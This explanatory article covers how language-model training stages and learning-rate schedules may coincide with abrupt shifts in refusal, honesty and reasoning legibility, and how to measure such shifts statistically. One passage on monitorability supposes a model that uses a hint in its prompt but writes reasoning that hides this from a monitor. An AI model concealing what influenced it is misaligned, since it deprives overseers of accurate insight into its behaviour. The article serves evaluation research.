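# Scheduled Training Transitions and Abrupt Changes in Refusal, Honesty and Reasoning Legibility

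## What is a scheduled training transition?

A scheduled training transition is a planned, discrete change in how a developer trains a language model, such as new data, longer inputs, a higher learning rate or a different objective. A modern model goes through several of these transitions between random weights and finished assistant. The developer knows roughly when each will happen, so if a model stops refusing harmful requests or its written reasoning becomes impossible to follow, the most recent transition is an obvious possible cause.

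### Some vocabulary

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, to improve those probabilities. The loss measures how bad they are. For each token in the training text, take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then average:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

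A model's loss on a token falls from 0.69 to about 0.11 as the probability it gives the right token rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A gradient step moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers the loss L on the current batch of text. The new weights are θ − η∇L, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. (Real optimizers rescale the gradient first, but η still controls the step size.) A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The data mixture is the share of the training text that comes from each source, such as web pages, code and academic papers.

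### One run from start to finish

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-jp-4* that, for many of the strongest models, nobody outside the companies that trained them knows the full schedule. OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion weights, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published its data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints in *Olmo 3*. The table covers the smaller model's training up to its reasoning version, OLMo 3 Think, which writes out its thinking before it answers. Approximate step counts are the amount of data divided by the batch size.

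| Stage | Data | Objective | Learning rate | Longest input | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, the rest mostly mathematics | Predict the next token | Rises to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ over 2,000 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8,192 tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens (about 1.4 million steps) |
| Mid-training | 28% web pages, 20% code, 19% synthetic mathematics, 14% question answering, 8% reasoning traces, 6% instructions, 5% PDFs | Predict the next token | Starts at 2.074 × 10⁻⁴ with no warmup, falls in a straight line to 0 | 8,192 tokens | 100 billion tokens (about 48,000 steps) |
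| Long-context training | 34% long documents, 66% mid-training data | Predict the next token | Rises to 2.074 × 10⁻⁴ over 200 steps, falls in a straight line to 0 | 65,536 tokens | 50 billion tokens (about 12,000 steps) |
| SFT | 2.27 million prompts with reasoning and answers | Imitate the answers | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,768 tokens | 45.4 billion tokens |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs of answers | Favour the better answer of each pair | Peaks at 8.0 × 10⁻⁸, then falls in a straight line | 16,000 tokens | About 1,200 steps |
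| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts | Earn reward on the model's own answers | Constant 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,048-token prompts, 32,768-token answers | 1,400 steps |

Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The team saved structured material, such as question-answer pairs and chats, for later stages.

That material enters in mid-training. The share of web pages drops from 76% to 28%, and synthetic text replaces much of what was removed. The 7B model's combined mathematics score rose from 23.5 at the end of pretraining to 59.8 at the end of mid-training, which used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining. About 1% of the mid-training mixture comes from Tülu 3, an older instruction dataset from which Ettinger and colleagues also took their later safety prompts. The model therefore probably saw some examples of refusal in mid-training, well before the stage meant to teach refusal.

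Long-context training multiplies the input length by eight and changes how some layers of the network represent a token's position. The developers kept two thirds of the data short because a test mixture with the proportions reversed lowered scores on a set of general benchmarks by 2.5 points, while the mixture they chose lowered them by 0.8.

The remaining stages are together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with desired answers. Other reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the answers used for OLMo 3 Think. Around 90,000 of its prompts, or 4%, concern safety.

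Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. OLMo 3's version maximizes

$$\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and |y| the length of an answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the checkpoint that SFT produced, so the formula measures only how much more or less likely each answer has become since then. β controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model about a fiftieth of that size, so the pairs don't record human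 preferences, despite the method's name. They mostly teach better reasoning, and safety prompts make up about 6% of the pool.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them. OLMo 3 Think wrote eight answers per prompt. Each answer's learning signal is its reward minus the average of the eight, so if three are correct, those three get +0.625 and the other five get −0.375. If all eight score the same, every signal is zero and the training code drops the prompt. The prompts cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a reference and does not measure how readable the working is. Another language model grades the open-ended chat prompts, so "verifiable" describes those rewards only loosely. The developers also left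 out the penalty that many versions of the method use to keep the model near its starting point.

### Two learning-rate schedules

OLMo 3's pretraining used a cosine schedule. After a short warmup, the learning rate glides down from its peak to its minimum along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The T in this formula is the planned length of the run, which can change during training. The 7B model began on a curve planned for 5 trillion tokens, and the team later stretched the second half of the curve to reach 5.93 trillion. For the 32B model, they cut the curve off early.

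The other common schedule is warmup, stable, decay (WSD). The learning rate rises to its peak, stays there for most of the run, and drops only when the developer wants a finished model. Liu and colleagues chose it for LLM-jp-4, a pair of Japanese models trained on about 12 trillion tokens each, because with a cosine curve the developer has to commit to a stopping point, and any earlier checkpoint has already gone through part of the decay. With WSD they could copy the run, decay the learning rate to zero on the copy, and let the main run continue at full rate. For the first 6.3 trillion tokens of their 8-billion-weight model, the decay took up 100,000 of 3 million steps.

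The slope of a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) learning-rate schedule changes abruptly where the decay begins, whereas a cosine schedule is smooth after warmup. The start of the decay counts as a scheduled transition even if the data stay the same. With WSD, the main run and a decayed branch can also produce two different models at the same token count, and the decayed one scores noticeably better on benchmarks. OLMo 3's developers had a similar difficulty evaluating models mid-run with a cosine schedule. For the 7B model, they could lower the learning rate to zero at intervals to get a fair evaluation. This took too much compute at 32B, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

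### What changes at a transition

The broadest kind of transition is a new curriculum stage, in which the purpose of training changes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 3's predecessor, describes a stage of "late-stage curriculum training" that introduces specialized data near the end of pretraining, while the learning rate is falling. A data-mixture switch is narrower and changes only the data. LLM-jp-4's developers made one at 6.3 trillion tokens, replacing one collection of code with a larger one and adding rewritten mathematical web pages. They switched then because the run had gone through the main Japanese sources about once.

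A context-length extension lets the model take longer inputs. Developers do this at different points in training. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1's developers extended the context before mid-training, Qwen's did it after mid-training, and GLM 4.5's did it after supervised fine-tuning. The extension takes anywhere from under 20 billion tokens to 840 billion. So "the long-context stage" refers to different events in different models, and in GLM 4.5 it comes after the model has learned to behave like an assistant.

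A learning-rate restart, or re-warming, raises the learning rate after it has fallen. In OLMo 3 7B, mid-training is set to start at about seven times pretraining's final rate.

Finally, the objective can change, most sharply at DPO and RLVR. SFT still trains the model to predict the next token and mostly changes the data and the format. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, call SFT followed by reinforcement learning the dominant recipe for reasoning models, though not every developer follows it. LLM-jp-4, for example, stops after SFT and DPO.

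Several of these changes usually happen together. When OLMo 3 7B enters mid-training, the data mixture changes, the learning rate jumps and the batch size halves. When it enters long-context training, the inputs get longer, a third of the data is new, the position encoding changes and the learning rate climbs again from zero. If the model refused less often afterwards, researchers could not tell from the checkpoints alone which change was responsible. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvoLM* that splitting training into stages makes it similarly hard to evaluate how each stage's design choices affect capabilities. To address this, they trained more than 100 small models from scratch with different settings.

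LLM-jp-4 does contain one fairly clean case. Its mid-training began with new data and a re-warmed learning rate together. Later, however, the developers went from 4,096-token to 16,384-token inputs while keeping the mixture, the learning rate and the number of tokens per step as they were. (The next extension, to 65,536 tokens, coincided with the start of the final decay.)

Some changes at a boundary don't appear in a table of settings. At the end of mid-training, OLMo 3's developers averaged the weights from two separate runs of the 32B model, which changed the weights without a gradient step. Formatting can matter too. In a small experiment, the developers added the special markers that open and close a chat turn to the mid-training data. The model began to emit the markers in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because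 the scoring program couldn't read the answers. The developers left the markers out until SFT, so a format change that can look like a collapse in performance arrives at the same boundary as the first concentrated safety training.

### The behaviours in question

Refusal is the simplest of the four. For example, a model declines to give someone instructions for making a nerve agent. This differs from a model saying it can't book a flight because it has no booking tool, although developers call that a refusal too.

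A model is honest when it asserts what it has reason to believe and conveys how sure it is. A model that confidently supplies a citation for a court case it has no information about is not being honest, while one that repeats a wrong date from its training data is only mistaken. Tests that count wrong answers do not distinguish these cases, and neither does the usual definition of hallucination, which Hu and colleagues give as plausible but incorrect content.

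Reasoning legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek's developers found that reinforcement learning without prior SFT produced text that mixed languages, which a reader who knew only one of them would be unable to follow fully. The choice of training data can improve legibility. OLMo 3's developers removed post-training responses in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more of the text, to keep the model's thinking in English.

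Monitorability is how well a person or program reading that reasoning can tell what the model did or what influenced it. Suppose a prompt hints at the answer, and the model uses the hint but writes a tidy derivation that never mentions it. The reasoning is legible, but a monitor would miss that the model used the hint.

The question is whether abrupt shifts in these four properties cluster at scheduled transitions, and whether developers should concentrate their tests there. Timing alone won't settle this, because all five boundaries in the OLMo 3 7B run fall within the last 3 or 4 percent of its training tokens. Any behaviour that changes late in training, whatever the cause, will appear to have changed near a transition.

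## What would show that a behaviour shifted abruptly at a transition?

People who say that a behaviour "shifted at" a training transition may mean that the model behaves differently at the end of one stage than at the end of the stage before, that the behaviour changed quickly, or that the transition caused the change. Comparing checkpoints from the end of each stage can establish that the behaviour differs. Showing that it changed quickly requires closely spaced checkpoints, and showing what caused the change requires a control run that continues training without the transition.

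### Difference, speed and cause

Outside researchers mostly have to work with the checkpoints that developers release, often one per post-training stage. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared twelve such checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, an AI judge found harmful help in 39.0% of the base model's answers and in 8.9% after the Think version's SFT. That gap is far too large to be noise, but the two checkpoints can't show whether it opened in the first hundred steps of SFT or grew steadily until the last. They also can't show which part of SFT mattered. Similarly, Latif and colleagues don't attribute the safety gap between OLMo 3's Think and Instruct versions to reasoning training, because the two versions also differ in data and objectives.

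Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely a researcher can date a change. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the OLMo 3 checkpoints used in its experiments. Those around the start of mid-training are 814 steps before the end of pretraining, at the end of pretraining, and 1,000 steps into mid-training. Those 1,000 steps cover about 2 billion tokens, or 2% of mid-training. With this spacing, a researcher can distinguish a change at the boundary from one spread over the whole stage, but not a drop at step 50 from one at step 900. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter and need closer spacing. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used a checkpoint every 5 steps in runs of 40 steps, so it could date the onset of misbehaviour within a run.

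To test whether a transition caused a shift, a developer can copy the weights at the boundary, continue one copy with the old settings and the other with the new ones, and compare the two after the same number of tokens. Researchers have used such forks to study late pretraining data. For OLMo 3's mid-training, the control copy would stay on the web-heavy mixture at the final pretraining learning rate. The data, learning rate and batch size all changed together, so separating their effects would require further copies that each receive only one of the changes. Without such copies, a developer can do little except exclude the stage from the analysis. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) left the long-context and alignment stages off its training curve for Apertus, an open family of models from Switzerland, because those stages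 change several conditions at once.

Comparing against a control run can considerably reduce the estimated effect of a training change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 subtly harmful answers to medical questions. The original model refused 87.1% of a set of harmful requests and the fine-tuned one refused 62.3%, a fall of about 25 points. But a copy fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions refused 78.6%. About a third of the fall may therefore come from fine-tuning on any data, but the set had only 35 requests, so that third is within the noise. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found that harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's internal activations substantially.

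How quickly a behaviour changes does not show whether a transition caused the change. New data can cause a change that takes a whole stage to develop, and a sudden change can fall near a transition by coincidence. Coincidence is a real possibility, since *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found OLMo 3 and Apertus switching between behaviours during pretraining.

### Measuring concentration

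The question of clustering needs a number. Take a behaviour b, such as the refusal rate, measured at a series of checkpoints. Choose a short window around each transition and call the set of intervals inside the windows W. The concentration is then

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i\in W}|b_i-b_{i-1}|\;\Big/\;\sum_{i}|b_i-b_{i-1}|}{\text{share of training inside }W}$$

The numerator is the share of all movement, up or down, that falls inside the windows. If C is 1, the behaviour moves no more near transitions than elsewhere.

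In an invented example, a training run lasts 100,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and five transitions. Each window covers the 1,000 steps after a transition, so the windows take up 5% of training. The refusal rate stays around 90%, but it moves by 6 points in each window, sometimes up and sometimes down, and by a total of 20 points over the rest of the run. The windows account for 30 of the 50 points of movement, or 60%. Dividing 60% by 5% gives C = 12.

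C depends heavily on how much of training it is computed over. Suppose OLMo 3 Think's refusal rate changed only during SFT, at a steady pace, and the window covered the first tenth of that stage. The window would hold 10% of the movement but less than 0.1% of the whole run's tokens, because pretraining is so long, and C would be about 135. Computed within SFT alone, C would be 1, which is the right answer for a steady change. So researchers should compare windows only with other stretches of the same stage, or at least of post-training. They can also move the windows to random places within the stage and recompute C many times. If random windows often score as high as the real ones, the change is not unusually concentrated at the transitions.

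### Sampling error

If a model refuses a share p of n independent prompts, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n) (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With 500 prompts and 90% refusal, this is about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent samples is √2 times larger, about 1.9 points.

C adds up absolute differences, so these errors don't cancel. The average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors, so two neighbouring checkpoints of an unchanging model will differ by about 1.5 points on average. Over 100 intervals, noise alone adds about 150 points of apparent movement, compared with only 50 points of real movement in the invented run. Most of the run falls outside the windows, so most of the noise does too, and the measured C drops from 12 to about 3.4.

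On average, then, noise hides how concentrated a change is, but it can also produce false jumps. Among 100 noisy intervals, at least one will usually show a change of nearly 5 points even if the model never changes. A researcher who picks out the largest jump and only then looks for a nearby transition to explain it has a fair chance of finding one. It is much safer to choose the transitions and the window width before looking at the results.

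Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise. Some prompts are easy to refuse and others hard, and if both checkpoints find the same ones hard, that part of the error drops out of the difference. Miller's formula for the paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,r}$$

where r is the correlation between the two checkpoints' errors. With r = 0.8, the 1.9 points become about 0.85, and the 150 points of false movement become about 70.

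Sampling several answers per prompt also makes smaller changes detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the comparison ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another example, Wang averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. This works well for comparing two runs, but averaging across a transition blurs the change a researcher is trying to date.

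Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token, does not reliably make test results repeatable. Latif and colleagues tested the same checkpoints twice at temperature zero, with the same recorded settings. A fine-tuned model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one test and 5.5 points below it in the other. They then switched to sampling eight answers per prompt.

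The safest approach is to measure the noise directly. Kaplan tested every model twice and compared the results. On 180 questions about self-interest, two samples of the same model typically differed by about 3 points. This is more than the simple formula gives for 180 independent questions answered well most of the time, partly because the set consisted of six rewordings of each of 30 original questions. Models tend to do well or badly on related questions together, so these questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups could triple the standard error.

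None of this accounts for randomness in training itself. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion weights. Testing on more prompts would not remove this variation, because the model itself changes between checkpoints. Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that outcomes for some abilities fall into two clusters across seeds, so one series of runs can show a sudden breakthrough and another a smooth rise. If refusal fell 10 points at a transition in a single run, the drop might be due to chance. Few can afford to repeat a full pretraining run, but repeating a short stretch on either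 side of the transition with several data orders is much cheaper.

### Slopes that look like cliffs

A jump can be far larger than sampling error and still come from the way answers are scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all L of its tokens are correct, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the tokens are roughly independent, accuracy is about p to the power L. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, which looks on a graph like the sudden appearance of an ability.

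Their evidence came partly from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. More than 92% of the BIG-bench abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. For one family of models, the sudden jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives each option.

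Refusal tests have the same weakness. Suppose the probability that a model opens its answer with a refusal falls steadily from 60% to 40% over 50,000 steps, equally on every prompt. At temperature zero, the measured refusal rate would be 100% until the midpoint and 0% after it. A transition that happened to fall at the midpoint would seem to have caused the drop, even though refusals had been growing less likely for 25,000 steps. Real prompts differ, so they would cross 50% at different times and the measured drop would be more gradual.

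Later work has found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is especially relevant because it followed models through training instead of comparing sizes. On two multiple-choice exams, performance improved sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct choice. Zhao and colleagues' two clusters also remained under continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for breaks that appear in several continuous measures at the same time, which are harder to attribute to any one score.

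In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also criticise the smoother scores. Token edit distance, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for arithmetic, treats 2724 as nearly right when the answer is 9724. But they also describe Sun and Wang's analysis of thousands of models on twelve benchmarks, none of which showed a sharp transition. Some jumps clearly come from the scoring and others don't, so each case needs checking.

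The debate also produced a measure of suddenness, the emergence score, which divides the total range of a curve by the typical change between neighbouring points:

$$\frac{\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\{(y_i-y_{i-1})^2\}}}$$

Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 8.5, which is the 85-point range divided by the median change of 10 points. The full version of the measure adds a sign for the direction of change. According to Berti and colleagues, the "mirage" paper called a curve emergent only if it scored above 100. Refusal curves could hardly ever score that high. With 500 fresh prompts at each checkpoint and 90% refusal, noise alone produces a median change of about 1.3 points, so even a late drop from 90% to zero would score only about 70.

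For refusal, developers can record the probability of a refusal, or a graded harm score, alongside the pass rate. If both jump, the model probably changed quickly. If only the pass rate jumps, a slow drift probably crossed a threshold. The threshold still matters to users, who get refusals one week and harmful instructions the next, but a developer tracking the underlying probability could have anticipated the change.

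### When the test changes too

Transitions often change how a model phrases its answers, how long they are and what format it expects, and any of these changes can distort test results. The crudest refusal tests look for set phrases. One of the measures in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) checked six responses that an automatic heuristic had failed to recognise as refusals. Four did refuse, but in different wording, and only one was a real safety failure. If SFT teaches a model a new way to decline, a phrase-matching test can record a collapse in refusals when only the wording has changed.

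AI judges cope better with new wording. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, and found that scoring errors made up only 2 to 16% of the variability in comparisons. But a transition may change the very features of style or length that the judge is sensitive to. The judge and its instructions also have to stay fixed for the whole run. Menezes and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the judge's prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 points. In their own tests, the judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer, and the average covered only the other four without indicating that any were missing.

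When a model starts to write long reasoning, it may run out of space before it gives an answer, which can distort measurements of its safety. In Latif and colleagues' tests, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the harmful requests in one set. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but the unsafe rate would have been 11.7% if the missing answers had counted as safe. A developer who counts missing answers as refusals could see safety appear to improve at the start of reasoning training merely because the model finishes fewer answers.

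Whether the model reasons before answering also affects the result. With identical weights, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rates of four Qwen3 models by 1.7 to 9.1 points. Kaplan found a much larger effect in the other direction. After fine-tuning on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, Qwen3.5-9B gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions about as often as the control copy when it reasoned first. With reasoning off, it gave them 30 points less often. Comparing a base model that answers directly with an SFT model that reasons first therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reasoning.

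Chat format is the hardest of these problems, because a base model has usually never learned one. Researchers often give it worked examples instead. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) used four per task, because base models tend to do poorly without them. A tuned model normally receives the question inside the chat template from its training, and the wrong template can make its answers unusable. Menezes and colleagues tested their model, before its safety training, on four questions in its own format and in three unfamiliar ones. The average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote fell from 0.656 to 0.347, and it answered a question about photosynthesis with text about a photograph. A low unsafe rate from a model in that state would not measure its willingness to refuse.

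Testing the checkpoints before and after SFT in both the plain format and the chat template helps separate the effect of training from the effect of the template. If refusal also rises in the plain format, the template alone can't explain the change. Another approach is to give every pretraining checkpoint the same short fine-tuning before the test, as Sun and Dredze did for ordinary language tasks. They found that some gains from further pretraining showed up only after fine-tuning. Applied to refusal, this method would measure how easily each checkpoint learns to refuse rather than how often it already does.

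### Dips and lasting shifts

When the training data change, a model may do worse on earlier tasks and then recover, a pattern known as a stability gap. Suppose refusal falls from 90% to 80% within 500 steps of a transition and returns to 90% by step 3,000. The concentration measure adds up movement in both directions, so with close enough checkpoints the total is 20 points, the same as for a permanent fall from 90% to 70%. With checkpoints only at steps 0 and 3,000, the total is zero.

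Researchers should therefore also report the net change, which is the rate at the end of the stage minus the rate just before the transition. To measure it and any temporary dip, they need to test the model just before the transition, several times soon after it, and at the end of the stage. They should test the control run at the same points in case it drifts too. The net change is what matters for the finished model. A dip matters mainly if someone uses a checkpoint saved during it, or mistakes it for a permanent loss and changes the training to fix a problem that would have gone away on its own.

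## What does a change of learning rate or data do to a network?

A network might get worse at a transition for two main reasons. A higher learning rate makes the weights jitter more widely around good values, which raises the loss even if the data stay the same. New data move the weights away from values that suited the old data, and nothing corrects this until performance on the old data has already dropped. Both effects begin within the first few steps, so an abrupt change near a transition is plausible. But the evidence for them comes from loss and test accuracy, and hardly any of it concerns refusal or honesty.

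### Noise and the learning rate

Each training step estimates the gradient from one batch of text, so every step contains some random error. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, work out what this does to a model with a single weight x and the loss

$$L(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$$

The best value of x is 0, and the curvature a measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. The true gradient is ax. Suppose each batch adds an error with mean zero and standard deviation s. A step at learning rate η then gives

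$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)\,x_t-\eta s\,\xi_t$$

where ξ is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The first term shrinks the distance to 0 and the second knocks the weight away again, so it never comes to rest. The variance v of its position follows

$$v_{t+1}=(1-\eta a)^2v_t+\eta^2s^2$$

The variance stops changing when the two terms balance, at v = ηs²/(a(2 − ηa)). The average excess loss is half of a times v:

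$$E=\frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta a)}\approx\frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

The approximation holds when ηa is small. The curvature cancels out because a weight fluctuates less in a steeper direction, but a fluctuation of a given size raises the loss more. In a network with many such directions, each one therefore adds about the same amount to the loss, and the total increase is proportional to the learning rate.

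For example, if a = 1 and s = 2, the excess loss is about 0.010 at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 0.105 at a rate of 0.1. Raising the rate tenfold increases the model's loss by about 0.095 on the same data.

After a sudden change of learning rate, the gap between the loss and its new level shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηa)² per step, or roughly as exp(−2aηt), where η is the new rate. When the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss closes 95% of the gap in about 15 steps if a = 1. The reverse change takes about 150 steps because the steps are smaller. In a flatter direction with a = 0.01, the same changes take about 1,500 and 15,000 steps. A real network has both steep and flat directions, so its loss should start rising immediately after a restart but may take much longer to level off.

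A higher learning rate can also make a steep direction unstable, even if it was stable at the old rate. If ηa exceeds 2, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight further from it than before.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps, mostly at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, and lowered the rate over the last 1,000 steps to a final value that differed between runs. Except at the smallest final rates, the loss was close to 3.145 + 110η, where η is the final rate. By this fit, ending at 6 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴ raises the loss by 0.055. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, above the lowest rates tested. This fits the slow settling just described, because the weights don't have time to settle if the rate falls too fast.

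How fast the excess loss grows with the learning rate depends on the noise. The derivation assumes that the gradient error is equally large everywhere, but *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) measured an error that shrank as the gradient did. Under plain gradient descent, the excess loss would then grow with roughly the 2.3rd power of the rate. For optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient, that paper derives a loss floor proportional to the square of the rate, while Liu and colleagues derive one proportional to the rate itself. In all of these results, a higher rate leaves a higher loss. Quadratic models have also described real training surprisingly well, and *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) used one to predict the loss curves of transformers under several schedules.

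At the start of OLMo 3 7B's mid-training, the learning rate rises about sevenfold and the batch size halves. Halving the batch doubles the variance of the gradient error, which *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also assumes in its model of language-model training. According to the formula, the excess loss from noise would rise towards about 14 times its previous level, then fall as the learning rate decays to zero. This figure is rough because OLMo 3's optimizer isn't plain gradient descent.

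### Re-warming on unchanged data

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested such changes on language models that they wanted to update without retraining from scratch. Those models had ended pretraining at a low learning rate, so the researchers had to raise it for the models to learn much from new data.

In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) continued training Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million weights that had already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. When they trained it on newer web data, its loss on the Pile rose quickly. To test whether the new data caused this, they raised the learning rate again and trained the same model on another 50 billion tokens of the Pile itself. The loss still rose, and the models did not return to their starting loss.

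Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured the effect in a 405-million-weight model, also trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They raised the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ and recorded the largest increase in Pile loss.

| Peak rate after re-warming | Continued on the Pile | Switched to SlimPajama, a newer English collection |
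|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | +0.20 | +0.45 |

An increase of 0.10 means the model gives the correct tokens about 10% less probability on average (as a geometric mean), and 0.35 means about 30% less. If the effects of the rate and the data are additive, the rate accounts for a little under a third of the rise at the lower peak and a little under half at the higher one. A copy that stayed at 3 × 10⁻⁵ did not show the increase, so resuming training alone did not cause it. However, each setting had only one run.

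Ibrahim and colleagues also noticed that the re-warmed models failed to recover quickly, even on familiar data. Their curves cover the first 100 billion tokens of a schedule planned for 300 billion, and at that point a cosine schedule is still at about 78% of its peak learning rate. In the quadratic model, the noise stays high while the learning rate does, which may explain the slow recovery.

They then tried a schedule that avoids re-warming by holding the learning rate constant across three 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama. The loss still jumped at each boundary but recovered immediately. They attribute the jumps to resetting the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients and had to rebuild them from scratch. Such a reset is easy to overlook, and a model tested just after one could show a change that has little to do with the learning rate or the data.

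### Cooldown, merging and warmup

Lowering the learning rate can quickly reduce the loss. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a 210-million-parameter model at a constant rate for 26,400 steps, then lowered the rate to zero over the last 6,600. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, dropped sharply as soon as the cooldown began. Changing how the rate fell during the cooldown also changed the shape of the perplexity curve.

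Before the cooldown, the model in the same study was better at predicting training batches it had seen recently. After the cooldown, it no longer had this advantage on the last batches, because it had seen them at a learning rate close to zero. When an example appears in training therefore affects how much the model retains from it.

Much of the benefit of cooldown comes from reducing noise, and a developer can get a similar benefit by averaging checkpoints. *WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why. An equal average of four consecutive checkpoints keeps everything learned before the first in full, because all four contain it. Only three contain the update between the first and the second, so that update gets a weight of three quarters, and the next two get a half and a quarter. The average is the model that would result from shrinking the later updates step by step, as a falling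 learning rate does. OLMo 3's developers used the same idea when they averaged four checkpoints of the 32B model to evaluate it mid-run.

Tian and colleagues compared learning-rate decay with checkpoint averaging on a 16.3-billion-weight model that had trained at a constant learning rate for 10.2 trillion tokens. One copy went through a normal decay over 400 billion more tokens. The other kept training at the full rate, and they averaged its checkpoints. The averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, and the decayed model scored 62.67.

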